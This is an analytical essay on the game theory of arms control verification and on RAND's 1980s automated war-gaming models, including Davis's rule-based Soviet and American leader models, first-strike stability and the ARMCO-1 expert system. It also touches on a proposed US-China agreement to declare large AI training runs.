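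American officials often described verification systems only by their probability of detecting violations. In 1979 Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told senators that the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in a system that would detect at least 90 per cent of violations. O'Neill pointed out that anyone can achieve 100 per cent by making an accusation on any evidence, however weak. A proper description must plot the chance of a correct accusation against the chance of a false one for every standard of proof the inspector might adopt.

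All these models also assume that both sides agree on what counts as a violation. O'Neill compared twelve American charges against the Soviet Union with the replies of the Arms Control Association. Six of the disputes were about facts, such as whether certain bombers had gone out of service. Two were about the meaning of the treaty, and two, including the SS-25 dispute, were about both. In another case, the radar at Krasnoyarsk, the Association agreed that there was a clear violation. Better evidence could therefore have settled half the disputes and helped with two more.

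### A partner of unknown type

In January 1991, less than a year before the Soviet Union broke up, some American experts argued that strict verification no longer mattered much. Weissenberger tried to work out when they would be right. In Weissenberger's model, the inspector does not know which of three kinds of partner it faces. A "complier" keeps the treaty whatever the inspector does, a "violator" always breaks it, and a "deterrable" partner breaks it unless the monitoring is good enough.

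In the simplest case there are no violators, so the partner is either a natural complier or deterrable. The inspector's payoff is 1 when it correctly accepts compliance, 0 when it misses a violation and, say, 0.5 when it accuses an innocent partner. If it verifies strictly enough to deter cheating, both types comply, but it will make some false accusations. At a rate of 10 per cent, these reduce its average payoff by 0.05. If it does not verify at all, it makes no false accusations, but a deterrable partner will cheat, and the inspector's payoff will be 0 instead of 1. Not verifying is therefore better when the chance that the partner is deterrable is below 5 per cent.

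The result applies less widely than it seems to, because the inspector can also give up on deterrence and monitor leniently, challenging only on very strong evidence. Weissenberger found that doing nothing is strictly the best policy only if challenging a violation would not limit the damage at all. In most real cases a challenge would do some good, since a government that knows about forbidden missiles can at least prepare for them. But when compliance is very likely, lenient monitoring is barely better than none.

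These calculations treat monitoring as free, and including its cost would strengthen the case for doing without it. However, Weissenberger acknowledged that cooperative inspections can build trust. An inspector that gives them up because it expects its partner to be a complier may lose a way of finding out whether that is true. That seems a serious risk when trust is as new as it was in 1991.

### When a better system gives less certain evidence

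Eugene Rostow, President Reagan's first arms control director, said in 1981 that the administration would seek treaty provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely. O'Neill used a game to show that this can be the wrong aim. The inspector in the game does not know how strongly the other state wants to cheat, and compares two indicators:

| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
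| Reads "guilty" after a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Reads "guilty" after compliance | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of a violation, given a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of a violation, given an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |

The improved indicator makes fewer errors of both kinds, yet when it reads "guilty", a false alarm is as likely as a violation. This is because the other state knows about the improvement and cheats much less often, so the inspector starts out far less suspicious. A government that judged the two systems by how sure it felt after an alarm would choose the less accurate one, under which its rival cheats more than half the time.

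O'Neill also found a case in which a better indicator increased cheating slightly, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. The new indicator was especially good at avoiding false alarms, so the inspector could be more cautious about accusing. False accusations fell from 24 to 10 per cent of innocent cases, while the chance of catching a violation hardly changed. The other state anticipated this caution and took a little more risk, but both sides still preferred the new system.

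O'Neill chose these numbers to prove that such things can happen, and they do not show how often. They still refute the general claim that ambiguous evidence is a sign of bad verification. They also complicate the case for better data processing, since the effect of better processing depends on how the other side responds.

### The interest in restraint

The threshold b/(b + c) helps explain the most basic objection to relying on verification. Much of what a cheating state loses is the treaty itself, because the other side is likely to withdraw. If the state puts little value on the treaty, c may be close to zero. The threshold is then close to 1, so the inspector would have to catch practically every violation.

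Krass had made the political version of this point in SIPRI's *Verification*. Like Bertram on the SALT II charges, he thought worries about verification might be a convenient way to avoid limits. His example was the Reagan administration's claim that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons.

Monitoring can do more when both sides would like to spend less on weapons. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Competitive Model of Arms Accumulation* models two rivals who each care about consumption and leisure as well as defence. They build fewer weapons when they can observe each other's stocks than when they can't, even without a cooperative agreement. But both rivals in the model have a reason for restraint from the start, and observation only helps them act on it.

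Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint, and that better monitoring may even make agreement harder. His test case is a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs in advance. Software that detects hidden runs more reliably can also reveal more secrets from the same records, such as how quickly a country can mobilise its computers. The inspected state may then restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

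This makes Wittman's paradox less reassuring. In the worked example, better sensors cut inspections from 40 to 25 per cent. If an inspection reveals secrets worth 0.5 to the inspected state with the old sensors and 1 with the new ones, the expected loss rises from 0.2 to 0.25 although inspectors come less often. The state would have less reason to join, though it would still have no reason to cheat once it had joined. Daley proposes designing monitoring to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and letting the inspected state check what leaves the site. He admits that nobody yet knows whether this would work against a determined government.

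The recent history of US-Russian limits supports the objection. New START, the last treaty to limit the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a political agreement to renew its limits, although both governments could still count missiles.

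## Simulations and expert systems for analysts and negotiators

Brams and Kilgour's games need a payoff for every outcome and leaders who pursue those payoffs consistently. Paul Davis doubted that anyone would reason like that in a nuclear crisis. He trained in chemistry and physics, worked at the Department of Defense, and then directed a large project at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to put more lifelike leaders into a simulation. SIPRI gives only the title of his chapter in Din's book, "Knowledge-based simulation for studying issues of nuclear strategy". Davis and his colleagues described their methods at length in RAND reports between 1983 and 1989, though the chapter may differ from those reports.

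### Why the Pentagon wanted automated war games

In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised the state of American strategic analysis. *Automated War Gaming* (Shukiar, 1985) explains that analysts had two main tools, war games and computer models. In a war game, teams of people played the superpowers and worried about allies, threats and escalation. The games were realistic in that respect, but nobody could repeat one properly, because a new team would decide differently and the old team already knew what had happened. A computer model could repeat the same war as often as analysts liked, with one number changed each time. But it left out human behaviour, so studies often came down to counting the weapons that each side would have left.

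The critics also thought that Americans were measuring the wrong things. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) quotes Fritz Ermarth, who had argued that Soviet planners paid less attention to stylised missile duels than to surprise, timing and the survival of command and control. If Ermarth was right, Americans could learn little about what would deter Moscow from calculations of these duels. The board wanted a method that combined the two tools, and RAND began work on one in April 1980.

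### Programs in place of players

RAND replaced the human teams with programs it called agents. Red Agent made the Soviet decisions and Blue Agent the American ones. Scenario Agent, later renamed Green Agent, made decisions for other countries, such as whether France would commit its forces. Force Agent was a numerical model that kept track of armed forces worldwide, moved them and calculated the results of combat. People could still take over any of the teams.

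The first Red Agent, which RAND showed to officials in January 1981, did not reason about strategy at all. It described a situation by its position on 15 scales, such as the location and level of the conflict. The programmers had stored a fairly small number of situations with a suitable action for each, and the program took the action belonging to the nearest one. With x for the new situation, y for a stored one and w for the weight of each scale, the distance is

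> d = √[w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + … + w₁₅(x₁₅ − y₁₅)²].

Somebody had to choose the weights, which meant deciding how large a change in location equaled one step of escalation. Davis (1984), in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming*, called the program "essentially a black box", although it persuaded officials that a machine could make quick and plausible decisions. Later versions used if-then rules in a specially designed language, ABEL, which analysts could read and change without being professional programmers.

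These versions also modelled a chain of command. Each superpower had a model of its national leadership, and below it models of its global command and of the commanders in individual theatres. Force Agent ran the clock, and at each step the system checked for events that required a decision. If an event was part of the plan, such as the capture of an objective, the theatre commander moved to the next phase. If an event contradicted the plan, such as the enemy using nuclear weapons when the plan was for a conventional war, the clock stopped and the commander referred the matter upwards. If necessary, it went to the national leadership, which could choose another plan.

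The national command models were the most unusual part of the system. Since nobody knew how Soviet leaders would behave in a war, RAND wrote several Soviet models, known as "Ivans", and matching American "Sams". *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes how an analyst first wrote a short essay on a leader's values and temperament, then filled in a checklist, sketched the leader's main choices, and finally wrote detailed rules.

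Ivan's temperament could change how he interpreted an event. Davis and Winnefeld imagined American forces going on worldwide alert. An adventurous Ivan who despised the United States might see the alert as the least the Americans could do, and therefore as a sign of timidity. A more cautious Ivan might be alarmed and change his plans.

### From a crisis in Iran to a decision

In RAND's early experiments, the simulated conflict began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, spread to Europe and ended in nuclear war between the superpowers. Davis and colleagues used a smaller, hypothetical crisis in the same region to explain how a national command model makes decisions. In this scenario, Soviet forces have invaded Iran, and the United States has put a small "tripwire" force in their way, which the Soviet Union can't attack without bringing America into the war.

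The Soviet model first assesses the situation by reducing a mass of detail to a few broad judgements about the war's progress, prospects and risks. It can also revise its assessment of the American leader. It then decides how far to escalate, what to aim for and which strategy to use. The Ivan in this example is an incrementalist, a version that favours small steps, and it provisionally aims for a quick conventional victory in the region.

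Before carrying out the plan, the model tests it in a game within the game. The opponent in this inner game is based on the Soviet view of the United States, which may be wrong, so a plan can pass the test and fail in the main game. If the test predicts failure, the model tries other strategies, then other objectives, and finally a different level of escalation. This Ivan would probably end the war with partial gains rather than use nuclear weapons or attack Europe.

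He would do so because the analyst who wrote his rules had ranked the alternatives in that order. An analyst with a more pessimistic view of Soviet leaders could rank escalation above withdrawal, and the same tripwire would lead to a wider war. The simulation therefore works out the consequences of an opinion about Soviet leaders but can't test that opinion. It still has some use, because two analysts who disagree about the outcome can look for the rule on which they differ.

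RAND had also not yet put the whole design into operation. In May 1985 Shukiar listed learning about the opponent, and acting on a mistaken picture of him, among the missing features. A year later, Davis and colleagues had still not used the national command models in an applied study.

### What might lead to a first strike

In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) examined why anyone would launch a large nuclear attack on a rival's homeland. He called the study "something of a think piece" and used the structure of the models to organise his argument rather than run a set of simulations. He wrote nine short scenarios, compared them with psychological research on bad decisions, and sorted the causes into a diagram of routes to a first strike.

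In one scenario, a leader who had always thought a first strike suicidal becomes convinced that the enemy is about to attack, and strikes first because he thinks it must be better than going second. In another, a submarine commander hears that his homeland is under attack, loses contact and fires his missiles against procedure, although the attack was only a limited demonstration. In a third, a leader expects neither to win nor to survive, but fears that his communications may fail before he can retaliate, so he fires first to make sure he destroys the enemy.

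Davis concluded that most routes to a first strike involve desperation and fatalism more than calculation. He thought that analysts overemphasized the vulnerability of weapons, although in at least two scenarios one side could gain an advantage by striking first. His conclusion depends partly on which scenarios he chose to write, so it doesn't show how common each route would be. Psychology gives it some independent support, because people under stress ignore unlikely events, exaggerate the merits of the option they favour and see their opponents as purely malicious.

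He also wanted to define stability over a longer period, as the probability of no first strike in, for example, the next hundred years. Small risks look much worse over such a period. If each serious crisis carried a 1 per cent chance of a first strike (an invented figure), the chance of getting through fifty crises without one would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. On this view, avoiding crises is at least as important as managing them well.

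To show how a model could represent such decisions, Davis wrote sample tables of rules. One describes a mainstream leader who is in an ongoing war but not yet desperate. These are three of its rules, for cases in which the leader thinks an enemy first strike very likely:

| How much striking first would improve survival | How much waiting would weaken retaliation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | Very much | Prepare to launch under attack |
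| Moderately | Much or very much | First strike |
| Much or very much | Any amount | First strike |

Launching under attack means firing after warning of an enemy attack but before its warheads do their damage. The leader's answer depends heavily on what he believes about survival, and two more tables show how temperament could alter that belief. Suppose his advisers estimate that the results of a first strike would be very bad in the worst case, bad in the expected case and very good in the best case. Davis's "conservative" rates the prospect as very bad overall, while his "optimist" rates it as mixed.

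Davis expected a desperate leader to give more weight to the best case. If this leader began to judge his chances of survival as the optimist does, and nothing else changed, he could move from the first row of the table to the second, where he would strike first. A calculation of the missile balance would not show this change.

Davis also offered a more rational way to decide. A leader should compare the benefit of going first, multiplied by the probability that the enemy will otherwise attack, with the benefit of avoiding nuclear war, multiplied by the probability that the enemy will not. If avoiding war is worth 100 times as much as going first, a first strike makes sense only when the leader is more than 99 per cent sure that an attack is coming. Warning systems could hardly justify such confidence, since they had already given false alarms of Soviet missiles because of computer errors.

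### Rules that nobody can check

RAND could not build or test its system the way developers build and test a medical expert system. They can question doctors who have treated thousands of patients and compare the program's diagnoses with patients' actual illnesses. But as Davis put it, "no one has fought a nuclear war", and nobody had fought a modern war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact either. In *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation*, Davis (1988) described a field with "no body of acknowledged experts or experimental data". He therefore did not call RAND's system an expert system, although it used many of the same techniques.

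He replied that analysts should expect less of the models. They should run several Ivans and Sams and treat even individual rules as open to change. The models could then reveal assumptions and suggest possibilities that nobody had considered, but they would not be used to make predictions. He also thought that refusing to write down a view of an opponent was worse, because people would still hold one and nobody could examine it.

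Davis and colleagues proposed several substitutes for ordinary validation. They asked whether the models usually did as well as experienced teams in war games, considered the factors that former policymakers thought important, made decisions in a way that seemed realistic, and helped analysts argue more clearly. They thought their prototypes already passed every test except the first, but admitted that their conclusions were "inherently and unabashedly subjective".

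Most of these tests compare the program with the opinions of people who have never fought a nuclear war. If former officials and the writers of the rules share a mistaken idea of Soviet leaders, the program will pass. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Davis quotes at length, had warned of the same problem in war games played by people. A game can produce a valuable idea, but the idea must still pass the usual tests, and coming up in a realistic game is not evidence for it.

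Davis's reply therefore holds if the models are used to help people think, but not if they are used to forecast. This difference is easy to forget once a computer can simulate hundreds of wars. If 70 out of 100 runs ended in nuclear use, an official might take the risk to be 70 per cent, when that figure would reflect which leaders and crises the analysts had put in. Davis ruled out using the models to recommend decisions during a real crisis. He thought that parts of them, such as the lists of important factors, could serve as checklists, but that leaders should reach the decisions by talking to one another.

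### ARMCO-1 and a judgement about silos

By 1987 many people had negotiated arms control treaties and seen where they went wrong, and Din's ARMCO-1 could in principle draw on their experience. However, SIPRI gives only the title of his chapter, "ARMCO-1: An expert system for nuclear arm control", and no other known source describes the program's inputs, rules, outputs or intended users.

An invented example, which does not come from ARMCO-1, shows the kind of judgement that such a program would have to make. One side has 1,000 missiles in silos. The other has 1,000 missiles with three accurate warheads each, and so can aim three warheads at every silo. The negotiators are considering two proposals. The first halves both forces, and the second also limits each missile to one warhead. Suppose that every warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others:

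| | Silos | Attacking warheads | Warheads per silo | Silos that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the treaty | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 8 |
| Both forces halved | 500 | 1,500 | 3 | 4 |
| Halved, with one warhead per missile | 500 | 500 | 1 | 100 |

Despite its size, the 50 per cent cut leaves the silos as vulnerable as before and reduces the number that survive. It also leaves the attacker with an advantage, since by aiming two warheads at each silo it could use about 333 missiles to destroy 480. With one warhead per missile, it would have to use all 500 to destroy 400, losing more missiles than its enemy.

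A program could easily contain a rule for this:

> IF the attacker would have more than one accurate warhead per silo after the cuts  
> THEN warn that the proposal leaves an incentive to strike first.

The arithmetic is useful because a negotiator under pressure might judge a proposal by the size of the cut. But the warning could also mislead, because the rule ignores missiles in submarines, and a country that keeps enough of them safe can retaliate even if it loses every silo. Mobile missiles would be harder to hit than silos, which may improve stability, but they would also be harder for satellites to count. Somebody has to decide how to weigh stability against verification, and the two governments may well disagree. A limit on warheads per missile would also restrict the Soviet Union more, because in 1987 it relied more heavily on large land-based missiles. Soviet negotiators would have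 had good reason to distrust a program in which an American had chosen the weights.

Davis's work also raises doubts about the ratio. His mainstream leader cares little about how many missiles are left after a nuclear war, because he does not expect his country to survive one in any meaningful way. Even so, Davis wanted governments to get rid of forces that rewarded a first strike, since a frightened leader might act on an advantage that he would ignore when calm. On that view the second proposal is still much better, but because it gives a frightened leader less reason to strike first, which the number of surviving silos does not measure.

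### Computers at the negotiating table

ARMCO-1 is the clearest sign that anyone in the book wanted computers to help people working on treaties. Davis and Winnefeld, by contrast, expected the Pentagon and the armed services to use the RAND system to test war plans, forces and new technologies, and to study escalation.

In 1989 Davis made proposals somewhat closer to arms control, including war games and briefings for future leaders and better displays of information. An officer's chart might show that waiting to be attacked would greatly reduce the damage to a certain class of enemy targets, which makes waiting look unwise. A chart of deaths in the leader's own country could show a catastrophe whichever side struck first. Both charts might be accurate, but the second is much more relevant to the decision. Davis also wanted American officials to encourage the Soviet government to take similar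 measures, and to give it accurate technical analysis so that its leaders would understand the folly of a first strike as well as Americans did. This would have been cooperation between rivals, but not a tool for negotiating a treaty.

By 1985 RAND's Force Agent was supporting a study of NATO's defence, and Davis later mentioned unpublished work on launching under attack that used the decision models. No known account describes a delegation using either ARMCO-1 or the RAND system in arms control talks.

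The obstacles were partly human. In *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, Bennett and Davis (1984) reported that even in a war game it was hard to learn how to combine people and machines effectively. Davis found that the organisers of such games were reluctant to use anything that looked like a decision aid, and he thought they had some reason to be. Many of these aids had failed, often because their technically minded designers did not understand policymakers' concerns.
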